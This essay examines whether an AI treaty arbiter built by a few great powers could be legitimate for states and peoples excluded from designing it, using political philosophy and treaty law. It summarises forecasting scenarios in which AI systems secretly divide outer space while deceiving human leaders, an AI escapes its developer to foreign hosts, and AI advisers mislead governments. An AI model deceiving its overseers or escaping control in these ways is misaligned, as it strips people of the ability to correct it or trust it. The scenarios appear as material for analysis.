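# The legitimacy of an AI treaty enforcer built by a few great powers for those left out of it

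## What the arbiter would be and whom it would leave out

An AI treaty arbiter is a proposed AI system that would judge whether powerful states are keeping an agreement and have the means to enforce it. A few rival states, perhaps with their leading AI companies, would design and build it together because none of them trusts the others' promises. The arbiter would need hard power, the ability to compel by force or by physical control of things such as weapons or data centres. Nobody has built one. The idea took shape in forecasting scenarios and essays of 2025 and 2026, written by people who feared a war between the United States and China over advanced AI. Most of these works are about whether the rivals could trust such a machine. But the arbiter would also govern everyone who had no part in designing it, and a bargain between two great powers does not obviously give a machine the right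 to make and enforce rules for these outsiders, a right that philosophers call legitimacy.

### The promise a rival cannot make

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are quarrelling over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If they fight today, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. A peaceful split of 60 to 40 would leave both better off. But B is growing fast, and in a year it would have a 90 percent chance of winning. War would then be worth 90 − 20 = 70 to B, so B would accept no less than 70 in a settlement, leaving A with at most 30. B may sincerely promise today to honour the 60–40 split next year, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. A foresees this and fights now for 40 rather than wait for 30, although both sides would have preferred the split. Political scientists call this a commitment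 problem.

An enforcer stronger than either side removes A's reason to strike first. If it will hold B to the 60–40 split however the balance of power shifts, A can accept the deal, and B gets 40 instead of a war worth 20. Inside a country the state enforces agreements, which is why people sign contracts with strangers. *Freeing Thucydides*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. According to the post, states have sometimes built an enforcer over themselves: the American states handed hard power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty. But rival powers have never trusted a global institution with the force it would need to bind them. On this view, an AI in control of weapons might serve as such an enforcer, because it could come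 with strong guarantees that it will keep following a fixed set of rules.

The post sets two conditions for such a deal. AI systems must be able to construct it, and people must trust them. The first condition could fail because the parties lack information. Inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, does not show how it will behave. One side could subtly sabotage a system that both sides train, and every checking device must itself be checked. The post argues that the parties need only enough verification, since a settlement may be much better than the alternative, and that AI systems have options human institutions lack, such as training a successor together or keeping its weights in joint custody. As for trust, the post argues that leaders will by then rely on AI to run their armies and economies, and that the same systems will explain why the deal is better than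 the alternative. That seems weak reassurance, because a leader who takes an AI's advice on whether to trust AI has no independent check.

Small agreements could accumulate without one grand conference to settle everything. The post expects them to ratchet quickly towards comprehensive and permanent ones, until a single system holds the world's hard power. It labels all this "speculative", and one reader objected that rising stakes could just as well push the parties into war before any deal is ready.

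Near its end, the post concedes the point that matters most to outsiders, which is that the settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties agree to it. If those people have bad goals, the deal could lock those goals in. If the AIs are loyal to leaders personally and not to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could expropriate everyone else and make the result permanent. The post says earlier that everyone would rather give up hard power for good than leave the balance open to challenge, but "everyone" can only mean everyone with hard power to give up. A country with none has little to trade. The calculation in which A and B divide 100 also includes no third country. Part of that 100 might belong to somebody else, and the split would be just as stable. Outsiders would still gain something from the settlement, since great-power wars usually hurt other countries too.

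### Consensus-1

The most detailed picture of an arbiter comes from forecasts written as stories. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which then replaces both of them. The replacement makes trust unnecessary. If one country cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it must fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1 and all of its rival's infrastructure. Once most of the hardware runs Consensus-1, a secret data centre is also unlikely to succeed, because the cheater's own systems will search for it. In the story, the deal turns out to be a sham, a compromise between two AIs whose goals had drifted away from those of any human.

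The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes the treaty in more detail. Three AI systems negotiate it in December 2027, after a drone strike on a data centre and threats of nuclear war. Elara-3 acts for the United States. Deep-2 is China's leading system and has aims of its own. Agent-4 is an American-made system that escaped its developer and has found hosts in more than a dozen other countries. The three agree to design Consensus-1 together. In public, Consensus-1 enforces an arms-control treaty for AI, which first bans further AI development and later replaces the ban with a "speed limit". In secret, it also guarantees half of outer space to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. Only the highest levels of the American government know about this division of space.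 Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their own host governments only about the treaty.

Consensus-1 can enforce all this only if it runs on most of the world's AI chips, so factories must make new "treaty-compliant" chips that can run nothing else. The AIs expect that to take nearly a year. In the meantime, the signatories shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors, which makes large-scale training impossible. Inspectors from several nations guard the data centres that stay open. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips, which they hope make up less than 5 percent of the total. The first compliant chips arrive in the spring of 2028, and by the end of that year Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips worldwide.

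The United States and China sign the treaty, along with the few other countries with enough computing power to disrupt a pause. The rest of the world reacts with relief and some unease. Many people in the countries that host Agent-4 worry about depending on a system they do not fully trust, and there is talk of pulling out when the shutdown damages the economy. But no outside state refuses the treaty, demands a change to it or tests its limits. In the decades that follow, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall after learning too late what their AI advisers had agreed to, and countries join a US-led world government.

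The story is not evidence that any of this would happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape it, commented that the sequence felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the war games his group runs. But the story does show how signing a treaty differs from building its enforcer. In its commentary on the scenario, the AI Futures Project explains that the AIs rightly trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, while many world leaders trust it wrongly. The leaders believe the treaty is much narrower than it is, are far easier to fool than the AIs, and see few alternatives apart from war. China's government signed the treaty but is in effect an outsider. The scenario's writer also tried an ending in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, but dropped it after running into problems. It is unclear from the commentary whether those problems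 reflected the limits of the writer's imagination or real obstacles to such an outcome.

### Inspectors, obedient agents and kill switches

Rivals could try to police a deal without an arbiter, for example by hiring inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of this kind, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the race towards AI much smarter than people. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China would be the two members of an Executive Council and would govern by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would track AI chips, inspect data centres and monitor large training runs. A state questioned about its conduct would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed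 a violation, it could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, and national governments would then decide what to do. Members could leave on twelve months' notice.

People make all of those decisions, and any of them may hesitate, ask for better evidence or refuse. Because the council acts by unanimity, either power could presumably block a ruling against itself, so part of the commitment problem remains. With an AI arbiter, the penalty would follow automatically from the verdict. Its builders would want it for that reason, but outsiders would lose the chance to persuade an official to hold back. Human inspectors don't give outsiders a say in drafting the rules, though, and two great powers can exclude other states with or without an AI. Scher and colleagues write that decision-making power in their agreement reflects geopolitical realities, and that an agreement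 is easier to modify when few parties have to agree.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes something milder. States would deploy AI agents that obey their own government except where an instruction would breach a treaty which that government has accepted. An American agent would refuse an American order to start a training run that such a treaty forbade. It would not punish anyone, and it would have no authority over a data centre in a country outside the treaty. The article bases the scheme's legitimacy on state consent, but grants that third states may regard some treaties as unjust. They might have cause to, since if a treaty permitted its members to attack a non-member's data centre, an agent would have no treaty-based grounds to refuse the order.

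A mutual threat could also stand in for an arbiter. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, describes "Plan A", an American–Chinese deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Kokotajlo and Rodriguez, 2026) explains that the plan creates no single global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the data centres that the other has built since signing, which is possible either because they have kill switches or because they are in third countries. The suggested sites are Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones, so even this plan involves outsiders, as hosts to buildings that a great power may destroy.

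In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can reveal a breach but does not give either state a reason to go on accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. An arbiter with hard power would meet that objection by enforcing the terms whether or not the parties still accepted them, but it would make the arrangement less flexible. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that it is no good for AI soldiers or police to refuse unlawful orders if they will not defend themselves against unlawful reprogramming. An arbiter would likewise have to resist tampering by everyone, including its own builders. Shulman concluded that many parties should audit the motives of such systems together and that, ideally, a large supermajority should approve them. Neither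 *Freeing Thucydides* nor the Consensus-1 stories include such a step.

### The people outside the room

Other states are the most visible outsiders. The world has about 8.3 billion people, of whom about 1.4 billion live in China and 350 million in the United States. If those two countries were the only builders, about 6.5 billion people, or 79 percent of humanity, would live under an arbiter their governments did not design.

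A limit on AI is easiest to negotiate between two countries, but the builders could not exempt the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped advanced AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to sign in the end, some out of concern about the danger, some for benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and some under economic sanctions. These states would be joining a treaty whose terms others had already settled, which lawyers call accession. A few would have more bargaining power than the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Under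 the draft, states with such leverage may get a seat on the council.

Peoples without a state of their own could not sign. The Kurds live mainly under four governments, any of which might accede on their behalf without asking them, and many Indigenous nations are in a similar position. Taiwan governs itself and its factories are essential to the scheme, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China, a likely builder, claims it as Chinese territory.

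The publics of the builder states are also left out unless someone consults them. In the Consensus-1 scenario, American voters don't know about the deal over outer space. The 79 percent figure is therefore a minimum. If a few officials in each capital set the terms in secret, nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people are outsiders. People not yet born would be left out too, and they would inherit an arbiter that, unlike a human government, need never age or lose office.

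An arbiter could be legitimate for some of these groups but not for others. American voters who had formally approved the treaty would have a weak case that the arbiter had no right to bind them, while a Kurdish engineer in Iraq would have a much stronger one.

### Country C

Suppose two builders have deployed an arbiter that limits every AI training run in the world to a total of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the cap in MIRI's draft. Country C took no part in the talks and never signed. Its government wants a model that works well in the national language and can help run public services, so its engineers carry out a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1. The arbiter detects the run and disables C's data centre, without hurting anyone and without approval from a human official in any country.

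Most of this has a precedent in MIRI's draft. Article I requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to enforce the ban on states that have not signed, though it does not oblige members to enforce it themselves. Article XII allows members to act against any state on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, first with measures such as trade restrictions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks. The attackers must limit collateral harm, give their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden activity stops. The Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, which means the United States and China would review it. In the case of Country C, the arbiter acts as both attacker and reviewer.

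C can say that it broke no promise, because it made none. It can add that companies in the builder states did the same thing on a larger scale before the cap existed. By one estimate, developers had trained about 30 models by 2025 with more than 10²⁵ operations each, which is more than ten times the cap. The builders can say that a dangerous AI would not stay inside C's borders, and that the cap would soon restrain nobody if everyone who declined to sign were exempt. But they cannot say with any confidence that C's run was dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system, and they proposed a low cap for that reason.

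## What it means for an enforcer to be legitimate

Country C could have two reasons to stay under the cap. A training run above the cap might be dangerous, in which case C should not carry it out, whether or not anyone objects. C might also have a reason to respect the cap simply because the arbiter enforces it, but only if the arbiter is legitimate, meaning that it has a right to rule C. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council have such a right. They distinguish this right from perceived legitimacy, the widespread belief that a body has it. People who disagree about whether the WTO is legitimate usually want to know whether it has the right to rule, so a poll would not settle their disagreement.

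Philosophers call a reason to follow a rule "content-independent" if it holds whatever one thinks of the rule. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even the pointless ones. If the arbiter is legitimate towards C, C's engineers have a reason to stay under 10²⁴ operations even if they know their model is harmless. If the arbiter is not legitimate towards C, C has to weigh only the danger of the run and the likely penalty.

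Writers disagree about how much a right to rule includes. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) uses a strong sense, in which a state has the exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them obey and to coerce those who refuse. Some other philosophers mean only a permission to coerce, which leaves subjects with no duty to obey. In that weaker sense, the arbiter does no wrong by disabling C's data centre, and neither does C by building the next one out of the arbiter's reach. Buchanan and Keohane take a position in between, in which people under a legitimate institution have content-independent reasons to comply with its rules, or at least not to interfere, but not necessarily a duty to obey every rule. They think the strong sense is too demanding for global institutions, which generally do not wield coercive power. The arbiter would wield it, so its builders need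 to defend a stronger claim than the WTO has ever made.

### Law, control, justice and the consent of the strong

The treaty behind the arbiter might be lawful. On one common view, an institution is legitimate if states created it by consent, through the recognised procedures of international law. This view does not support the builders' claim to authority over C, which never consented. But suppose that C's ruler, a general who had seized power and jailed the opposition, had signed the treaty. The arbiter's action would then have a legal basis, but Buchanan and Keohane deny that his signature could give the arbiter a right to rule C's people, because a government without legitimacy has none to pass on.

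The arbiter's success against C doesn't prove anything about its rights either. Simmons treats stability as at most a good quality in a state, though people sometimes call a regime legitimate because it has held a territory unchallenged for a long time. If control were enough to give the arbiter rights, it would gain more of them whenever it acquired a new weapon. Effectiveness still matters, but less, because an enforcer that never caught anyone would burden its subjects for nothing.

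C might also complain that the cap is unjust, since companies in the builder states trained larger models before it existed. Even if C is right, Buchanan and Keohane would say that the arbiter could still have the right to enforce the cap. People disagree so much about global justice that hardly any institution could win broad support if only fully just ones had the right to rule, and progress towards justice requires working institutions. On this view, C should try to reform an unfair cap rather than defy a legitimate arbiter, although extreme injustice would destroy the arbiter's legitimacy. Even a perfectly fair cap would not give whoever has the most powerful AI the right to enforce it.

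Henry Kissinger used the word "legitimacy" differently in *A World Restored*, his study of diplomacy after the Napoleonic wars. He called an international order legitimate when all the major powers accept its framework, at least enough that none tries to overturn it out of dissatisfaction, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles. He warned against confusing this with justice. He even thought each power should feel slightly cheated, because a settlement that completely satisfied one would leave all the others completely dissatisfied. By his reckoning, the settlement reached at the Congress of Vienna lasted almost exactly a century.

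An arbiter would almost automatically be legitimate in Kissinger's sense, because the major powers would build it and would not switch it on until they accepted it. Kissinger's test measures only whether an order has made enemies strong enough to overturn it, so an objection from C, which is too weak to do that, would not count.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* shows what can happen when an enforcer is designed to be acceptable to the powerful. It proposes a superintelligent AI with the narrow job of keeping world peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of an American–Chinese treaty, and aims for a design that no powerful actor would want to stop. The post suggests that bringing China in might require an exception in the AI's rules for an invasion of Taiwan, a sad but perhaps necessary concession. It cites the US Constitution as an encouraging precedent, since its drafters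 also had to compromise, including over the slave trade. The states represented at the drafting accepted that compromise, but enslaved people had no say in it, and the states' agreement gave nobody a right over them.

The post is much stricter about outer space. It imagines a treaty signed in 1700 in which England and the other major powers traded parts of Canada for the rest of the galaxy. It argues that nobody should honour such a treaty today, partly because those powers did not speak for current and future people. That reasoning seems to apply to Taiwan too.

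Kissinger's account does leave outsiders a little leverage. A settlement needs some principle that persuades states to accept it rather than merely submit to force, and a dissatisfied state can appeal to that principle against the states that wrote the settlement. After 1919 the principle was national self-determination. Hitler invoked it in 1938 to claim the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and by Kissinger's account this weakened the Western powers' resistance. If the builders justify their arbiter by the safety of all humanity, C could likewise remind them that its people are part of humanity, although Hitler also had an army to back his appeal.

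### A good thing to have

Most arguments for an enforcer concern what the world would gain from having one. For example, an enforcer that spares A and B a war seems worth building. Simmons calls this sort of argument a justification. On his account, to justify the state is to show that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable on balance and preferable to every feasible way of living without one. Legitimacy, by contrast, is a special relation between a particular state and a particular person, and it depends on their actual history together. In the tradition of John Locke, which Simmons defends, the history that matters is the person's consent. A state can therefore be legitimate towards some of its subjects and illegitimate towards others, although it cannot be partly legitimate towards any one of them.

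Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company has no right to enrol you without your consent and send you a bill, even if it is efficient and charitable, offers excellent policies and treats its willing customers impeccably. C is in much the same position as the person enrolled. The arbiter may well have made C safer by preventing a war, but we don't usually think that doing people a favour they didn't ask for gives someone the right to order them around.

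Keeping the arbiter's job small would not change this. The night-watchman proposal borrows its name from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued for a minimal state that does little more than protect people from force and theft. As Simmons reads him, even a minimal state would lack legitimacy if it imposed itself by force on people who had not consented. It would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its subjects. On this reading, an arbiter that did nothing except keep the peace could still lack legitimacy for C if it was imposed on C by force and without its consent.

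Simmons's view does allow the builders some enforcement. On this view, a state may demand of unwilling inhabitants whatever one person may demand of another where no state exists, and everyone may demand that their neighbours not harm them. If C's run threatened people abroad, the arbiter could presumably stop it on the same grounds as anyone else with the means. But the cap also forbids harmless runs, and the right to stop dangerous runs does not include a right to set a cap at 10²⁴.

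The great powers that built the enforcer may reply that the scheme fails if any state stays out. Simmons writes that, for a Lockean, this counts against them, because an arrangement that cannot survive unwilling people merely not taking part has no right to coerce them to save itself. But he also says that people may refuse to join an arrangement essential to others' well-being only if it can succeed without them. A single uncontrolled AI project might wreck a worldwide halt, so a state left out of building the enforcer could still have a duty to cooperate, though it might owe that cooperation to a scheme it had helped design rather than to this one.

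Followers of Immanuel Kant would resist separating justification from legitimacy. Kant held that nobody's rights are secure without a common authority, so anyone who stays outside one threatens the rest, and everyone has an obligation to enter. On this view, the state doesn't need people's consent to be legitimate, because it is necessary. Simmons answers that someone who refuses to join a secure society but respects its members' rights poses a minor threat, which they can easily counter. That answer is weaker here, because one country with a dangerous AI might do enormous damage. His other answer, that an obligation to live under some authority is not an obligation to obey a particular one, is as strong here as it is for states. Perhaps every country must accept some control over advanced AI, but that would not show that the controller should be a machine that two of them designed.

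### A standard for global institutions

Few people have consented to any global institution, so all such institutions might fail Simmons's test. Buchanan and Keohane propose a less demanding test, which they call the Complex Standard, but they offer it only "for the time being".

They think requiring every state's consent would protect weak states but is not worth it, because it would also give tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states that act outside one. That claim is reasonable for the WTO but more doubtful for an institution that can itself disable a country's data centres.

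Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the consent of democracies, but they don't treat it as decisive. A weak democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO when staying out would hurt it so much, so its consent isn't fully voluntary. Voters also lose influence as officials delegate decisions to other officials, and a democratic government answers to its own citizens, not to foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane therefore adopt a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. A few such democracies may stay out without making it illegitimate, as Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002. States could keep their consent current by reaffirming the founding treaty at intervals. This would be awkward for an arbiter, because its value to the builders depends on their being unable to back out.

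They also reject global democracy as a test, at least for now. The world has no political structure through which everyone could vote on such institutions, no worldwide public that regularly debates common problems, and no agreement that it should have a global government.

Besides continuing consent, the standard has three substantive conditions. An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. One condition is minimal moral acceptability, which requires that the institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security, liberty and subsistence. Disabling C's data centre without hurting anyone would probably meet this condition. A long shutdown might fail it if the same building ran the country's hospital records and food payments. The suggested exception for Taiwan is a harder case.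 Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must do some good merely because it has the means. An arbiter that stood aside during an invasion would therefore not automatically fail, but it would be taking part in the invasion if it disabled Taiwan's defences or stopped other countries from helping.

The institution must also provide benefits that people could not get without it, which Buchanan and Keohane call comparative benefit. They question an institution's legitimacy if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too burdensome. An arbiter therefore has to do better than inspectors and mutual threats, as well as an uncontrolled race. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) concedes that a treaty's monitors would struggle to tell harmless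 AI work from dangerous work. An arbiter might have the same difficulty, and a false accusation would harm C more if no official could delay the penalty.

The remaining condition is integrity, which an institution lacks if its conduct departs flagrantly from its stated procedures or goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. They also cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Consensus-1 would fail this condition badly, because it announced an arms-control treaty and secretly enforced a division of outer space. An honest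 arbiter might do better than any human institution, since nobody could bribe it and it could treat every violation alike. But its builders could write their privileges into its rules, and it would still have perfect integrity if it faithfully applied a low cap to C and a high one to the United States.

### What outsiders would need to know

People outside an institution can seldom check whether it meets these conditions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require a legitimate institution to produce reliable information that helps its members coordinate, and to give usable information to whoever currently holds it to account. It must also make enough public for others to challenge its goals, the standards that apply to it and the choice of who judges it. If an institution persistently withholds such information, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer suspects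 a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

In C's case, the arbiter would have to publish its estimate of the run's size, how it measured the run, and its reasons for the cap, early enough for C's experts to reply. In *Public Constitutional AI*, a law article about the principles on which companies train AI models, Abiri (2024) points out that publishing those principles tells people what general rules a system is supposed to follow, but the reasoning behind any one decision may stay obscure. A limit on the number of operations avoids much of this problem because outside experts can check a count, whereas a ban on "dangerous" training would be far harder to review.

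Secrecy can be useful, because people would hide data centres better if the arbiter revealed exactly how it finds them. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm and ask only for a very strong presumption in its favour. They are also optimistic that scattered observers can restrain an institution. Campaign groups, journalists and scientists each know something about it, and its officials have a reason to behave because they cannot tell who knows what or when someone will put the pieces together. But an arbiter that monitored most of the world's computers might not be so ignorant, since it might know what its critics had found before they published it.

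The standard also requires an institution to be open to revision, because people disagree about its proper goals and may change their views. The builders would need to protect the arbiter from sabotage without blocking every legitimate correction. If only the builders could authorise a correction, C would have no channel for its criticisms.

### Who decides what is feasible

The condition of comparative benefit has a weakness when the same states build the arbiter and control the alternatives. Suppose we could score how well each arrangement turns out. An unrestrained race gives the builders 30 and the outsiders 20. An arbiter designed by the builders alone gives them 80 and the outsiders 45. One that outsiders help design gives the builders 75 and the outsiders 70. The builders prefer 80 to 75, so they refuse to share the design. They then say that a shared arbiter is not feasible and that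 their own is much better for everyone than a race. Both statements could be true in a sense, but the builders themselves made the better option unavailable.

Simmons makes a related point about states, that beating the worst imaginable alternative is not enough to justify an institution. Buchanan and Keohane do not say whose refusals may count when we ask what is feasible. The best reply on their behalf is that the builders cannot cite their own unwillingness to share an arbiter as proof that sharing is infeasible. They could accept a shared arbiter, since it would give them 75 instead of the 30 they would get from a race. If so, a shared arbiter remains a feasible alternative, and the exclusive one has a poor claim to legitimacy.

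This reply seems right to me in principle but hard to apply. Talks among 190 states might drag on until a war broke out. A shared arbiter would then be impossible for reasons unrelated to the builders' greed, and the exclusive one might be the best anyone could do. But builders who simply wanted the extra 5 points would also claim that a shared arbiter was impossible. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would need to know what the negotiators proposed and why they turned it down, which is the sort of information the standard requires institutions to provide.

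Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception that the builders would surely invoke. An institution that fails one or two of the substantive conditions may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative and having no institution would be bad enough. But there must also be reason to believe that it has the resources and political will to correct its faults. The builders could easily argue the first part by pointing to the threat of an AI war, but a promise to correct the arbiter's faults would be much harder to believe if they had made it permanent.

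### What people believe about their rulers

Following the sociologist Max Weber, many social scientists call a regime legitimate to the extent that its subjects believe its orders are binding or its rule is rightful. Abiri also uses the word this way and explains that rulers care about legitimacy because, without it, compliance is fragile and depends on constant surveillance and the threat of force.

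A human government struggles to rule by force alone, because it needs police and soldiers everywhere and they may one day refuse to serve. That gives subjects some power over their rulers. They might have no such power over an AI arbiter. If it could easily watch every large data centre and disable any of them at will, everyone in an excluded country could reject its authority without weakening it. The builders would still have to care what their own citizens thought, at least until the arbiter was in place, but they would have less reason than past rulers to win over outsiders.

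Simmons objects that the belief view would let a state make itself legitimate by indoctrination or mind control. People have often felt obligated to rulers whose only claim on them was irresistible power. The worry is more pressing for an arbiter, because the AI systems that advise a government or inform its citizens could also shape what they think of the arbiter. The leaders in the Consensus-1 story sincerely trusted it but were wrong about its purpose. Disbelief doesn't prove that a state is illegitimate either, since by Simmons's account deception, stupidity or weak will may lead people to reject a state that has every right to their support.

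Suppose a pollster asks 2,000 adults in C whether the arbiter has the right to enforce the cap, and 70 percent say yes. The result would help predict whether C's people will protest, or will back a government that tries to evade the cap. It would not show that the arbiter may coerce them, least of all the 600 who said no. People who answer a survey have not agreed to be bound by the majority's answer, and they might know very little about the arbiter.

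A more careful survey could still be useful evidence. The pollster might first tell a random half of the respondents that two foreign governments wrote the rules and that C cannot change them. If support was 70 percent among those not told this but 35 percent among those who were, much of the original approval would have rested on ignorance. If it was 70 percent in both groups, the builders could at least say that C's people had heard an important objection and were not moved by it. For Simmons, attitudes like these can at best be part of the argument that a state is legitimate. They would be stronger evidence if respondents had heard from the arbiter's critics as well as its builders, and if they could say no without fear.

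## Whether states that never agreed can be bound

Country C's simplest complaint about the arbiter is that nobody asked its permission. Put as an argument, the complaint has two premises:

1. An institution may coerce only those who have agreed to live under it.
2. The outsiders have not agreed to live under the arbiter.

The arbiter therefore may not coerce the outsiders, so anyone defending it against C has to reject one of the premises.

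The premise that no one may be coerced without their agreement can sound too strong. Hardly anyone has agreed to the state they were born in, yet most people think a police officer may arrest a burglar who never accepted the criminal law. Simmons keeps the premise and concludes that existing states are not legitimate, while many other philosophers would rather reject the premise. Even its supporters have to allow an exception for self-defence, since nobody needs an attacker's agreement before stopping him.

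The premise has more support between countries, because a treaty normally applies only to the states that joined it, while a country's law applies to everyone in its territory. C can therefore appeal to law as well as philosophy, and the builders would have to look for an exception.

### Treaties and third states

Lawyers call a country outside a treaty a third state. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. For obligations, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create them and that the third state expressly accept them in writing. Silence would therefore not bind C to the training cap.

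C could also accept some of the builders' terms and refuse others, for example by agreeing to inspections but not to the cap. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the basis for the Convention, illustrate this with a dispute between France and Switzerland. One article of the Treaty of Versailles stated that the old treaties on customs-free zones along their border no longer suited present conditions. Switzerland, which was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles, told France in May 1919 that it would accept the article, but not if this meant agreeing to abolish the zones. France later argued that the article had abolished them. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in 1932 because the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

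A treaty can give a third state rights more easily than obligations. Under Article 36, a third state is presumed to assent to a right unless it indicates otherwise, but a state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it. The builders could exploit this by giving every country a right to use a shared computing cluster on condition that it respects the cap. But as the International Law Commission pointed out, a state can always disclaim or waive a right, so this would work only if C wanted the computing. Under Article 37, if C had accepted a cap of 10²⁴ operations in writing, the builders could not lower it to 10²³ for C without C's consent, unless C had earlier agreed to let them.

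A treaty rule can also come to bind outsiders as custom, which Article 38 leaves open. Custom is law that grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Law Commission's examples include the Hague Conventions on land warfare and the neutrality of Switzerland. In such cases, the Commission explained, the treaty itself still has no legal effect on third states, but they have to respect the rule because states in general have come to accept it. The builders could hope that the cap would also become custom. But if a machine disables every data centre that exceeds the cap, compliance is poor evidence that states accept it. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can also generally stay outside it, so C would have reason to object early and repeatedly.

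Article 75 makes an exception for obligations that other states impose on an aggressor in line with the UN Charter. For example, the victors of a war might forbid the defeated aggressor to rearm. C has attacked nobody, so to use this exception the builders would have to argue that C's training run is itself a kind of aggression, which would greatly extend the concept.

### Fifty founders or two

The United Nations is at best a limited precedent for founders who make rules for everyone else. Under Article 2(6) of the *UN Charter*, the organisation must ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as peace and security require. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this bound non-members or only told the organisation what to do. The principles are also modest, and include settling disputes peacefully and not attacking other countries, which C should do anyway. Article 2(7) bars the UN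 from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except when it is enforcing peace. C and the builders would disagree about whether C's language model is a domestic matter or a threat to peace.

The builders do have a lawful route through the UN Charter, because UN members agreed when they joined to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and nearly every country is a member. If the Council found that uncontrolled AI training threatened peace and imposed the cap, C, as a member, would have a legal duty to comply. The United States and China could not do this alone, because a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Even if all five permanent members were builders, they would need four more votes.

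C could reply that its promise does not cover a machine that enforces a rule indefinitely without another vote, because C agreed to follow a council of governments that meets, argues and decides on each crisis. This reply would be weaker if the Council had to renew the arbiter's mandate every year, though the builders are unlikely to want that.

A different precedent followed the killing of Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, by gunmen in Jerusalem in September 1948. Israel was not yet a UN member, and the UN wanted to know whether it could claim compensation from the government responsible. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice said that it could. The court reasoned that fifty states, representing "the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create a body with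 "objective international personality", meaning legal standing that even non-members had to acknowledge. The judges were unanimous about claims for damage to the UN itself and split eleven to four over claims on behalf of victims.

Two or even five states building an enforcer could hardly claim to represent the vast majority of states. Two would be about 1 percent of the UN's 193 members, and five would be under 3 percent. The United States and China would have a larger share by population, but still far less than a majority. The International Court of Justice set no minimum for a vast majority, so a body with 150 members might well qualify.

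Even if the arbiter had this standing, C would owe it very little. The court defined the capacity to bring a claim as the capacity to protest, ask for an enquiry, negotiate or request a hearing before a tribunal. It added that a claim between states could go to a tribunal only if the states concerned consented. It also assumed that the defendant had already broken some obligation, and it did not give the UN power to create new obligations for non-members. An arbiter with the same standing could not tell C how large a model to train, though it could demand compensation if C's police injured one of its inspectors.

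The International Court of Justice held that the UN has whatever powers are essential to its duties, even if the Charter does not list them. These implied powers come from an agreement among the UN's members. The ruling therefore does not support an argument the builders might make, that an arbiter has power over the whole world because it must keep the whole world under a cap. If implied powers extended to states outside the agreement, any two states could acquire power over a third by founding an organisation and giving it a job that required such power.

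### Signing under pressure

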